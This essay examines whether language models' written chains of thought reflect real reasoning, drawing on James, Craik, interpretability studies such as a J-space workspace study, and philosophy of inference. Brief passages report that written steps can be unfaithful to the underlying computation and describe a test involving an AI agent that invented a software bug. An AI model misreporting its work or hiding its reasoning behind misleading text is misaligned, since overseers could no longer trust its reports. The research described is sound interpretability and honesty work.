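# Sequential Reasoning in Artificial Systems: How to Judge Whether a Chain of Thought Amounts to Understanding

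## Thought as a sequence of states

Sequential reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate states, each of which arises from the one before. People do it when they work out a sum on paper or track down a fault in an engine. Since about 2021, language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done something that looks similar by writing out steps before they answer. Researchers call the text between the question and the final answer a *chain of thought*, and companies now sell "reasoning models" trained to write long ones.

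Whether such a chain amounts to understanding is in dispute. The dispute is partly about evidence, because a correct answer that follows a page of sensible-looking steps could have been produced in several ways. It is also about terminology, since "thought" and "state" were borrowed from psychology, where different writers meant different things by them.

### James on the stream of thought

The American psychologist William James gave the best-known account of thinking as a sequence in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). His chapter "The Stream of Thought" starts from the fact that thinking goes on, then lists five characteristics that anyone can notice in it: thought belongs to somebody, it constantly changes, it feels continuous, it deals with objects outside itself, and it selects among them.

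Change and continuity matter most here. By change James means that no state ever comes back exactly as it was. A listener may hear the same note twice, but only the note is the same, since the second hearing takes place in a brain that the first has already altered. By continuity he means that states have soft edges. When thunder breaks a silence, the silence just gone is part of how the thunder sounds. He therefore turns down the words "chain" and "train", which suggest separate links, and prefers "stream". (So the phrase "chain of thought" revives the very metaphor he rejected. It fits written text rather better than it fits a mind, because text does come in separate pieces.)

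The stream of thought moves at an uneven pace, which James compares to a bird's flights and perchings. The perchings are its *substantive parts*, such as an image, a word or a conclusion, which a person can hold still and examine. The flights are its *transitive parts*, which lead from one substantive part to the next. James insists that these are just as real, and that there is a feeling of *if* and a feeling of *but* just as there is a feeling of blue. They are also very hard to observe, because someone who stops in mid-thought to catch one usually finds only the last word. As a result, James thought, every school of psychology had recorded the substantive parts and left out the transitive ones. Anyone who reads a chain of thought runs the same risk, because the text records the steps but not whatever carried the system from one to the next.

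James thinks the route a thought takes matters little. If several people start from the same experience and reach the same conclusion, one through English words, another through German and a third through pictures, some instantly and some with much hesitation, he says they have all had substantially the same thought. Words are merely the handiest material, because people can recall them quickly. James quotes a deaf teacher named Ballard, who remembered puzzling over the origin of the world about two years before he began to learn written language. The pattern of felt relations among the terms has to stay constant across these different materials.

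Words can also mislead, because a shared vocabulary and correct grammar can make a text feel as if it makes sense even when it doesn't. James notes that readers accept meaningless sentences when the words seem to belong together. His best example is a 784-page book, published in Boston, that reads as grammatical nonsense throughout. Today's language models almost always write fluent, grammatical text, so their readers need this warning more than James's did.

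### What reasoning adds to association

In a later chapter of the same book, "Reasoning", James asks how reasoning differs from a string of associations that happens to end in the right place. Association links whole things that have occurred together before: the dinner bell calls up dinner. Reasoning takes the thing apart. Faced with some fact S, the reasoner picks out one property of it, M, and M has a consequence P that S as a whole did not suggest. Laid out as a syllogism:

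- M is P.
- S is M.
- Therefore S is P.

This takes two abilities, which James calls *sagacity* and *learning*. Sagacity is the ability to find M inside S, and learning is the ability to readily recall what follows from M. He thinks sagacity is usually rarer.

His best example is a railway carriage standing in a station in winter, full of smoke from its stove. The brakeman says that the smoke will stop as soon as the train moves. When a passenger asks why, he answers, "It always does." The brakeman is right, but he is relying on habit. A sharper passenger could have reached the same prediction by reasoning, without ever having seen that stove. To stop filling the carriage, the smoke has to flow freely out of the pipe. A fluid leaves a pipe faster when another fluid streams across the opening, and a moving train drives air across the opening of the stovepipe.

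Both men give the same correct answer, so we cannot use it to tell them apart. James proposes to distinguish them by their ability to deal with data that are new to them. He applies this test to a friend's terrier, which ran home and fetched a sponge when its master made wiping gestures over a dirty boat. James attributes this to association, because the dog had seen the sponge in use. If the dog had failed to find the sponge and brought a mop instead, he would have been willing to call that reasoning, because the dog would have picked out the one property that sponges and mops share, which is that they take up water.

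The two chapters are in some tension. In the earlier one, James holds that the route a thought takes hardly matters if it reaches the same conclusion, while in the later one the route is what separates the brakeman from the passenger. The chapters are consistent if the earlier one lets only the *medium* vary (English, German, pictures) and the later one specifies the relation that any medium has to carry, that S leads to P because of M. James probably had this in mind, though he does not spell it out. It is also a sensible position to take on machines: a chain of thought need not resemble anyone's inner monologue, but something in the system has to connect S to P as M does.

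### Craik's small-scale model

James describes thinking largely from within. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, came at it as an engineer might, and asked what a mechanism would need in order to predict events. He found three stages:

1. *Translation* turns an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols.
2. *Inference* leads from those symbols to further ones.
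3. *Retranslation* turns the result back into events, as when a builder follows a design, or at least lets someone recognise that a prediction has come true.

The middle stage doesn't need the real bridge or chemicals because a model stands in for them. Craik defines a model as any physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. It need not look like the original. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it added together oscillations of different frequencies, and the sum matched the rise and fall of the water at a given place.

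Craik hypothesized that nervous systems do this too. An animal that carries a small-scale model of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out alternatives before committing to one. This is safer and takes fewer resources than testing them in the world, just as a designer can work out mentally that a bridge would fail before a train crosses it. Craik acknowledged that the evidence from anatomy and electrophysiology was scanty. He also thought that every model must break down somewhere, because it differs from what it models, and that a symbol is liable to mislead when it stands for two distinct things. The model does not have to be entirely in the head. He observed that people can do long calculations on paper that they could never manage without it.

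Researchers now call what Craik described a *world-model*, an internal representation whose states correspond to states of some situation and change as that situation changes. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that the system's success has to depend on the correspondence. Without this condition, almost anything would count as a world-model, because accidental correspondences are everywhere. Craik also wanted the animal to be able to run its model ahead of events and compare outcomes. Millière and Buckner treat that as a stricter condition, and it is worth keeping separate because a system might track a situation faithfully without being able to plan in it.

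A world-model may represent a situation as being in one definite state. Often, though, the evidence is consistent with several states, and then it is more useful to talk about a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of a situation, given everything observed so far. For example, after someone who has lost a key at home searches the kitchen without finding it, their belief state gives the kitchen a low probability and the hall and the bedroom each a higher probability than before. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply conviction or awareness.

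### The common form

James and Craik had little in common in their methods, but one formula covers both:

next state = f(current state, new input)

Here f is whatever rule or mechanism produces the change. For James, the state is the total condition of the brain and the thought that goes with it, and the senses supply much of the input. He remarks that an all-knowing eye could read a person's entire past from the present state of the brain. As this illustrates, something is a state in the full sense when the past affects the next moment only through what the present has kept of it. For Craik, the state is the current setting of the model, and f is the way its parts move one another. The input can stop for a while, as when a tide predictor runs ahead to calculate next week's tides.

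Very simple systems can satisfy this formula. Kelvin's pulleys do, and so does a combination lock, whose next position depends on its present one and the next turn of the dial. We therefore can't tell whether a system understands anything just from the fact that it passes through states. The interesting facts are what the states contain and what f does with them.

### How a language model produces a sequence

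A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. To write an answer it goes round the same loop again and again:

1. Software splits the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary.
2. The network converts each token into a list of numbers. At this point the list for a given word is the same wherever the word occurs.
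3. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*, often dozens of them, and every layer recomputes the numbers. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its *hidden states*.
4. Inside each layer a mechanism called *attention* mixes in information from earlier tokens and gives more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the network can connect "it" with "class". Software keeps what the network computed for the earlier tokens, so a new token can draw on stored intermediate results as well as on the words themselves.
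5. From the final layer the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should come out far ahead.
6. Software selects one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the loop begins again with a text one token longer.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, applies the state formula to this loop. The state is the text the model can take in at once, and f is the same function at every token. In his example, the software always takes the most probable token, and "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat". The prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" then lead to the same text. The network keeps no separate record of whether it produced "sat" or a user typed it. The stored results in step 4 do not change this, because the network would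 compute the same ones again from the same words. However, they can hold intermediate results that appear nowhere in the text, which researchers call *latent reasoning*.

James held that no state of mind in the stream of thought recurs, but a language model returns to an earlier state whenever someone gives it the same text. An experimenter can therefore go back to any point in a chain of thought, change one step, and let the model generate the rest again. Much of the evidence about what chains of thought do comes from experiments of this kind, which nobody can run on a person.

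Højer argues that a system that moves from one text to the next according to fixed probabilities, which mathematicians call a Markov process, performs statistical inference and should not count as a reasoner. The description is correct, but it also fits any machine with a finite memory, including a computer that checks proofs, so it does not establish his conclusion. His stronger argument is that training a network to match the statistics of text does not directly force it to treat logically equivalent prompts alike. Researchers have to measure whether it does so anyway. Millière and Buckner warn against skipping this measurement, and they use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "engineers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens".

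### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Having models write out their steps is a recent practice. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", which serves the same purpose as Craik's piece of paper. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues got models to write out their steps without retraining, by putting a few examples with worked steps in the prompt. They called this chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that telling a model to think step by step often worked without any examples.

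In 2024 developers began to build chain-of-thought reasoning into the models themselves. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published details of its own method in early 2025. According to Millière and Buckner, these models consistently outperform ordinary language models on reasoning tasks. Højer complains that over these years "reasoning" became the name of an output format. That seems fair as a remark about how the word is used, but a text can have this format regardless of the process that produced it.

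The main addition was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Earlier training had taught models to predict text from a large corpus, then to imitate good replies and favour those people ranked highly. In the new stage, the model writes many chains for the same problem, such as a competition maths problem or a programming exercise. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests. Training then adjusts the network to make the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so.

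The reward depends on the final answer and often on the expected layout as well. The basic version does not score the steps, so a chain can get full credit despite two errors that cancel out, or no credit because of a slip after nine sound steps. It also does not score whether the text truthfully reports how the network reached its answer. Some developers add further rewards, for readable text for example. Even without them, training puts indirect pressure on the steps, because steps that help the model reach correct answers become more frequent. This pressure favors useful text, which is often also valid and truthful, though the training does not require it to be.

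### Probes and interventions

A chain of thought is readable text, but hidden states are long lists of numbers, and researchers have two main tools for finding out what information they contain. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some quantity off the hidden states. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet", the next verb should be "are" because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is nearer. The researcher gathers hidden states from many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because a probe can pick up a quantity that has no effect on the output. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an *intervention*,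 a deliberate change to a prompt, a step or a hidden state, made to see what changes as a result. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's hidden states, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Researchers can test a written chain of thought in the same way, by changing a step while keeping the question fixed and checking whether the answer changes.

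### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that a machine "thinks step by step" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean a stream of experience, in which it feels like something to pass through these states. That was James's subject. He used "thinking" for every form of consciousness, and when he reworked the chapter for a textbook in 1892, he called it *The Stream of Consciousness*. Passing through a sequence of states does not imply experience, and Millière and Buckner point out that even some degree of agency would not imply it.

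People who say that a system thinks in steps may mean that it passes through a sequence of internal states. Craik made a similar claim about brains. Language models certainly do this, since engineers built them to compute layer by layer and token by token. Whether those states model anything is an open question in each case.

Or they may mean that there is a sequence of written steps, which anyone can confirm by looking. The written steps and the internal states don't always correspond. A model that immediately answers "391" when asked for 17 × 23 has passed through all its layers without writing any steps. Another model first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, then gives the same answer. Its derivation is correct, but reading the text more closely won't show whether the model got the answer from that derivation.

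## Which sequence to judge: written words or hidden states

The model that wrote out 17 × 20 and 17 × 3 before answering "391" produced two sequences, the text and the hidden states it computed while writing. An assessor can take either sequence as the system's thought, or treat both as parts of one process. A system that does well under one of these interpretations may do badly under another.

The written chain is easy to judge, because anyone can read it and check each step. The case for judging the hidden states is that all the computation happens there, and each token is only the output of one round. The case for judging both together is that every token comes from hidden states, and every later hidden state depends on the tokens so far.

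### Text as a memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use a thought experiment to answer what the written chain is for, if it isn't an explanation. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in, and in each interval you may add one word to the board. It makes sense to write down intermediate results. But you would probably do several sums in your head and write down only the last result, and you might use private abbreviations, so a visitor who came in later could easily misread the board.

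Levy and colleagues, like Højer, treat the text as the state. They add that its function is to make the next run possible, and that whether it also informs a human reader is a separate question.

Their main example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, which turn up in many counting problems. The series begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, the program pairs the first number so far with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on, then multiplies each pair and adds up the products. For the sixth number that gives

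(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 on the board to reach 42, but nobody would call those five numbers an explanation of 42, because they leave out the multiplications and additions. We can't even tell from them which calculation took place, since a different rule that uses only the previous number also gives 42 (14 × 18 ÷ 6 = 42).

Levy and colleagues then vary the program. One version computes two numbers per run and writes only the second, so the board reads 1, 5, 42. Another adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 on the next run, so the board reads 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This version works just as well, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that the written numbers were the ones it had computed.

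These variations don't apply equally to language models. The written chain is almost certainly incomplete, since one token can't record what dozens of layers computed, but a private code is only a possibility. Researchers have trained models to write irrelevant text, or even rows of meaningless dots, and still answer correctly, so the written words don't always contribute to the answer in the way they appear to. Those models needed special training, however. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that a model trained on huge amounts of ordinary language may tend to use words in roughly their ordinary senses, because an elaborate code would take extra computation. Assuming ordinary senses seems the better default until an experiment on a particular model suggests otherwise.

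For a given network, the text determines the hidden states, but a reader can learn little from the text about what those states contain.

### A single file from many processes

People may be in a similar position. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the human mind is roughly a serial *virtual machine* running on parallel hardware. A virtual machine exists only as a pattern of activity in another machine, as when a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console. Many brain circuits work at the same time, and Dennett denied that their results all come together in any one place. He thought habits, most of them learned along with language, produce the single-file stream of thought that people describe.

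He told a speculative story about how such habits might have begun. An early human asks aloud for help when nobody is around, hears the question, and thinks of the answer. The sound has connected two parts of the brain that were poorly linked inside the skull. A language model that generates a sentence and then takes it as input has a similar loop.

Dennett also thought that the brain keeps several versions of events in progress at once, and that which one becomes official depends partly on when somebody asks. If he was right, there may be no single correct answer about which sequence was a person's thought, and it would be odd to insist on one for a machine.

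The psychologist Bernard Baars (1988) proposed a more definite mechanism, the *global workspace*. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which discusses a recent test on language models. The brain contains many specialised processors, for vision, movement, language and so on, that work quickly and mostly in isolation. Conscious access consists of selecting one piece of information and broadcasting it to all of them, so that any can use it. The processors for speech also receive it, so a person can usually report what has entered the workspace.

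Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, expect two signs of such a workspace. It should hold very little at a time, and information should enter it abruptly. When someone consciously notices a stimulus, brain activity suddenly strengthens and spreads about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears, which they call *ignition*. An unnoticed stimulus causes only a brief local response.

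### Looking for a workspace in a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a search for something similar inside the company's Claude models. They began with reportability and looked for the parts of a hidden state that correspond to words the model could produce if the occasion arose.

Suppose a researcher nudges a hidden state very slightly in the middle of the network. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the probabilities of the next token and of later ones. The team's *Jacobian lens* captures this effect for each layer l:

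Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's hidden state at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a grid of numbers showing how much each entry of h(final, t′) changes when an entry of h(l, t) changes. The team averaged over positions and a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying a hidden state by Jₗ and then applying the network's usual final step ranks the words that the state tends to make the network produce.

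This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction among the hidden states. Usually only a few of these directions are strongly active in a hidden state. The team calls the combinations of up to about 25 of them the *J-space*, which accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states.

Interventions provide evidence that this small part matters. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranked "spider" highly in the middle layers, though the word occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the hidden state alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a set of 50 questions with one unstated link like this, such replacements produced the answer that fit the new link 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller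 Haiku 4.5.

Exchanging the link took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have taken effect in the same layers. The team also split what the hidden states held about each link into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. Exchanging the J-space part redirected 61% of answers. Exchanging the remainder redirected 28%, but only 6% when the team held the J-space part at its original value.

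A broadcast should serve many purposes, so the team also tried one exchange on many questions. When they replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Results were less consistent across 16 kinds of question. The exchange worked in 76 of 192 attempts, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. Results were especially poor for number words.

Routine processing seems to bypass the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while a model processed a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

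Two results bear directly on which sequence to judge. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered correctly without writing any steps, and the lens picked up 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. So a model can work through a short sequence that never reaches the page. The other result comes from removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, over a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed on questions with an unstated link, like the one about the spider. School maths problems survived the damage much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the page was holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold. (Anthropic's summary for general readers, which has Claude losing its "higher-order cognitive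 functions", leaves out that exception.)

### What "workspace" means there

The word describes a set of functions. A model can report what is in the J-space, bring a concept into it on instruction, reason with its contents, and use them in different tasks. Most processing does not involve the J-space. The J-space directions run through the same units that carry everything else, so the J-space is not a separate compartment. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found experience.

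Dehaene and colleagues call the finding a landmark, but they also list differences from the brain. The human workspace sustains its activity through recurrent loops, whereas a single run of a language model goes through its layers once. They note, though, that the layers can carry out serial steps and that generating token after token forms a loop. Twenty-five active directions also seemed like too many, since people hold perhaps three or four items in working memory. In a later test with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words presented so far showed up at any moment, and one or two in any single layer.

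The evidence for ignition is weaker. When the team blended the inputs for two country names, early layers changed gradually with the blend, while layers from about a third of the way up settled sharply on one country. That resembles ignition, but Dehaene and Naccache write in a heading that it has yet to be fully demonstrated. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace and very unsure about experience.

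Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models and invited these commentaries, so outside checks matter. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model.

The lens's most serious limitation for judging reasoning is that it returns a list of single words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related, and James's account of reasoning depends on that relation: S leads to P because of M. The exchanges provide part of the missing information by showing that P changes when M does, but they don't reveal the rule that connects the two.

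### One chain, several voices

If many processes produce a single sequence of words, the text may show traces of them. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, found that chains from reasoning models often resemble a conversation. They collected chains for 8,262 problems from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and four ordinary chat models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted questions answered within the same chain, shifts of perspective, conflicts between views and reconciliations of those views. At equal length, DeepSeek-R1's chains were about 35 percentage points more likely to contain question-and-answer than those of DeepSeek-V3, its closest ordinary counterpart, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective.

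The judge also divided each chain among speakers. When asked to rewrite "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", DeepSeek-R1 produced a chain in which one voice proposed livelier wordings and another objected that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original. The judge counted seven voices in that chain and one in DeepSeek-V3's.

To check such counts, the researchers tested the judge on 1,196 real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely (a rank correlation of 0.86). It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. However, every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge counts several speakers in text by a single writer.

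Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style has any effect by changing the hidden states of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a direction in those states that becomes active at words like "Oh!" in dialogue. Adding this direction while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles (for example, make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4) raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

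That is a large effect, but its cause is less clear. The same change also led the model to make nearly six more checks of its results per puzzle, and checking could help without any "society". Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis attributes most of the gain to a direct effect of the change, but such an analysis can control only for the habits that the researchers measured.

Their training experiments are also suggestive. A small model rewarded only for correct answers and the right layout began to question itself and raise objections as it improved. Models first trained on written dialogues then improved faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems, reaching 38% accuracy against 28% after 40 rounds. These models had three billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

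Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a chain is a discussion among simulated speakers or one system's simulation of a discussion. An assessor can also leave that open, but needs to notice when a sentence is only a suggestion. In "Maybe it's 12. No, that ignores the remainder", the system suggests a wrong answer and then rejects it, so marking the chain down as though the system had settled on 12 would be a mistake.

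### Steps that never become words

At the end of each round, a standard model reduces its last hidden state, which is often thousands of numbers, to one token. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) built a system that can skip this reduction, called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". For a set number of rounds, Coconut feeds its last hidden state directly back in as the next input, and then it returns to ordinary text to give its answer. The researchers first trained it on written steps, then replaced these in stages with continuous thoughts.

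One attraction of this design is that a continuous state can hold several possibilities at once. Take a small railway map with one-way lines:

- A → B and A → C
- B → D and B → E
- C → F
- F → G
- K → H

The question is whether a passenger starting at A can reach G or H. A written chain might follow one route at a time: A to B, B to D, dead end, back to B, B to E, dead end, back to A, A to C, C to F, F to G. Or it might list every station the passenger could have reached after each move, though this list takes more words as the map grows.

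Now give every station its own direction in the hidden state, and write **b** for B's direction, **c** for C's, and so on. One state can then contain a mixture:

| Moves from A | Written as a list | One continuous state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B or C | ½**b** + ½**c** |
| 2 | D, E or F | ¼**d** + ¼**e** + ½**f** |
| 3 | G | **g** |

At each move the network passes every station's weight along its outgoing lines. D and E lead nowhere, so after the third move only G, the answer, is left, with its weight scaled back up to 1. The network gets there without choosing between B and C. It can only track a limited number of stations this way, because the directions begin to interfere with one another when too many are active. In this example the weights only keep track of the search, and nobody is uncertain where the passenger is. So weights like these needn't be a belief state, even though they look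 like one.

Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved that a network with just two layers can solve problems of this kind with continuous steps, and that the number of steps it needs grows only with the length of the longest shortest route on the map. They proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Coconut's own results were mixed. It scored 97% on an artificial logic puzzle that needs search, against about 78% for the same small model with written steps, but only 34% against 43% on school maths. A comparison model that had learned to drop its written steps, without continuous steps to replace them, did about as well as Coconut on the puzzle, so the mixture of routes may not explain Coconut's advantage there.

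Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) took another approach, called *recurrent depth*. Their network can run a block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token, so it can use more computation on harder problems without writing more text. They trained a version with 3.5 billion parameters, and its scores on several benchmarks rose with the number of repetitions. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) examined that model on arithmetic. They found little sign of readable intermediate results appearing in order, and more repetitions brought only small gains there, so the repetitions aren't necessarily steps of reasoning.

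Training can also change what an ordinary model computes without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks and trained it to write a short reflection on principles such as honesty. They then tested it without interruptions, so it wrote no reflections. In one test, the model had to report on progress after a transcript in which an AI agent invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" had become more prominent in the J-space, and removing the directions for those words brought the score back up to 0.22. Someone who judged only the text of the test would have missed what produced the improvement.

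### Proposals for a persistent stream

Some researchers think these systems still lack the continuity James described. In a standard model, the results computed in the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a token. Researchers have proposed several ways to carry more of the state forward.

Jared Reser presented his theory of *iterative updating* as both an account of thought in the brain and a design for AI. In this theory, the contents of working memory change a little at a time, so each state overlaps with the one before. For example, A, B, C and D give way to B, C, D and E. The items that remain help determine what comes next. The design is theoretical and doesn't include a trained system to test whether a machine built this way would reason better. Overlap alone also can't be the deciding factor, because a language model's input text already overlaps almost completely from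 one token to the next.

Thea Aviss (2025) built the State Stream Transformer, which keeps a fading record of some hidden states and mixes it into the computation for later tokens. She applied it to an existing model without altering the trained weights, and reported 89% on a set of school maths problems and 91% on a set of science questions, both well above the original model's scores. The claim that persistence can help on benchmarks has therefore been tested at least once. Aviss also claims that the change brings out "metacognitive" behaviour, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it comes largely from what the model wrote about its own processing, and a model can write such sentences whether or not they are accurate.

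### Choosing what to judge

The choice should depend on the question. If the question is whether an argument is sound, the written chain is the right thing to judge, and hidden states are mostly irrelevant. The assessor needs the original text, since some companies show users only a summary. Assessors usually go wrong here by treating the chain as a transcript of the system's process. Readers unknowingly fill gaps in the chain from their own understanding, then credit the system with the missing steps.

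An assessor has to examine hidden states if the question is what a model had worked out before it answered, or if the model reasons without words. Assessors can easily read too much into these states, because a probe may find information that the network never uses, and a word near the top of the lens's ranked list is easily mistaken for a whole thought. They also commonly make the opposite mistake of assuming that a concept is absent because the lens doesn't show it, when it may be there in a form the lens can't pick up.

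Questions about understanding usually require judging both sequences, because the hidden states produce the words and the words then affect later hidden states. Judging both is the most informative choice, but also the easiest to abuse. A sympathetic assessor can excuse a poor written chain by saying that the model worked out the answer in its hidden states, or excuse unpromising hidden states by saying that it reasoned in writing. Assessors can prevent this by stating, before the test, which sequence the claim is about and what result they expect. Suppose the claim is that the model computes 17 × 23 by adding the written numbers 340 and 51. Changing the written 51 to 61 should then change the answer to 401. If the model still answers 391, the claim is wrong for the written steps. Anyone who then claims that the addition took place in the hidden states has to find it there and test it separately.

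## What inference and understanding require

If the model answers 401 after someone changes the written 51 to 61, its answer depends on that step. This dependence doesn't show that the model infers anything, because the reading on a bathroom scale also depends on who is standing on it, and nobody thinks the scale makes inferences. To show that a system infers or understands, an experimenter first has to say what would count as inference or understanding, and philosophers disagree about that.

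### Why a rule can't be just another premise

Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, found a puzzle in the simplest kind of inference. The Tortoise has Achilles write down a scrap of Euclid, which runs roughly like this:

- A: Two things that each equal a third thing equal one another.
- B: These two sides of a triangle each equal a third thing.
- Z: These two sides equal one another.

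The Tortoise accepts A and B, but he doesn't yet accept that Z has to be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing link, and the Tortoise agrees as long as it goes into the notebook too:

- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

Now the Tortoise has three premises, and he can accept all three and still doubt that Z follows. So Achilles adds D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then he needs E for the same reason. When the narrator comes back some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

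Achilles writes down nothing false, and the Tortoise accepts every line. But C only *states* that Z follows from A and B. Someone who adds C to the list still has to infer Z from A, B and C, which is the same kind of step from a longer list. However long the list grows, nobody has taken that step. Carroll offers no moral, but philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference can't be just another premise. At some point the reasoner has to act on a rule without first adding it to the list.

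The same is true of computers. A file that contains "p" and "if p, then q" will never produce q by itself. A program has to read those two lines and write "q". A programmer can store the program in a file too, but a processor still has to run it, and the processor is a physical circuit rather than another line in a file.

A language model's chain of thought is text, but the network makes the moves in the reasoning, using its *weights*, the numbers set by training. If a model writes "by modus ponens" (the rule that leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q"), those words may help a reader check the argument, but they aren't evidence that the network follows the rule. The philosopher Paul Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes an *argument*, a set of propositions, from an *inference*, a movement of thought, and on that usage a printed chain of thought is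 at most an argument.

### Three accounts of inference

Boghossian's own account of the movement, in *What is inference?* (2012), rests on the *taking condition*. Under this condition, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. In his example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained in the night, knows that rain wets the streets, concludes that they are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. He contrasts this with a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think how much suffering there is in the world. The second thought follows the first reliably, and because of what the first is about, but the man doesn't treat his own fun as a reason to believe that there is suffering in the world.

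This seems to restart Carroll's regress. If taking is a belief with the content of C, the thinker apparently has to infer from that belief as well. Boghossian thinks he can stop the regress. He says that in basic cases people simply have an intuition that the premises support the conclusion. He also says that a general state of mind can guide behaviour without further inference, as when a tennis player who intends to hit every ball on the left with a backhand does so.

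Others give up the taking condition. Crispin Wright (2012) does so because of the regress, and Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference. Boghossian's tennis example is a good one, but it works because the intention guides the player without serving as a premise. That brings his view closer to his rivals' views than he may want.

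Boghossian excludes machine inferences from his account. The kind of inference he cares about has three features: the thinker bases a belief on premises, those premises are good or bad reasons for it, and other people can hold the thinker responsible for reasoning well or badly. He says that people hold at most a machine's designers or users responsible in this way, not the machine itself. He presents the exclusion as a choice of subject, so no experiment on a machine could overturn it. However, the first two features don't mention responsibility, and experiments can provide evidence about both. A machine that had them would draw a conclusion when its premises supported it and refrain when they didn't, and it would do so because of that difference in support.

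Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, locate the rule in the architecture of the system. Their central notion is the *bare inferential transition*. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out its three conditions. The states involved have a sentence-like form, with parts that can recur in other states. A built-in rule applies to them because of that form. And nothing else intervenes to cause the transition. The rule might be:

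- X is F.
- If X is F, then X is G.
- So X is G.

The rule works equally well for black chairs, brown couches and things nobody has heard of. It also avoids the regress, because the system applies the rule without listing it as a premise.

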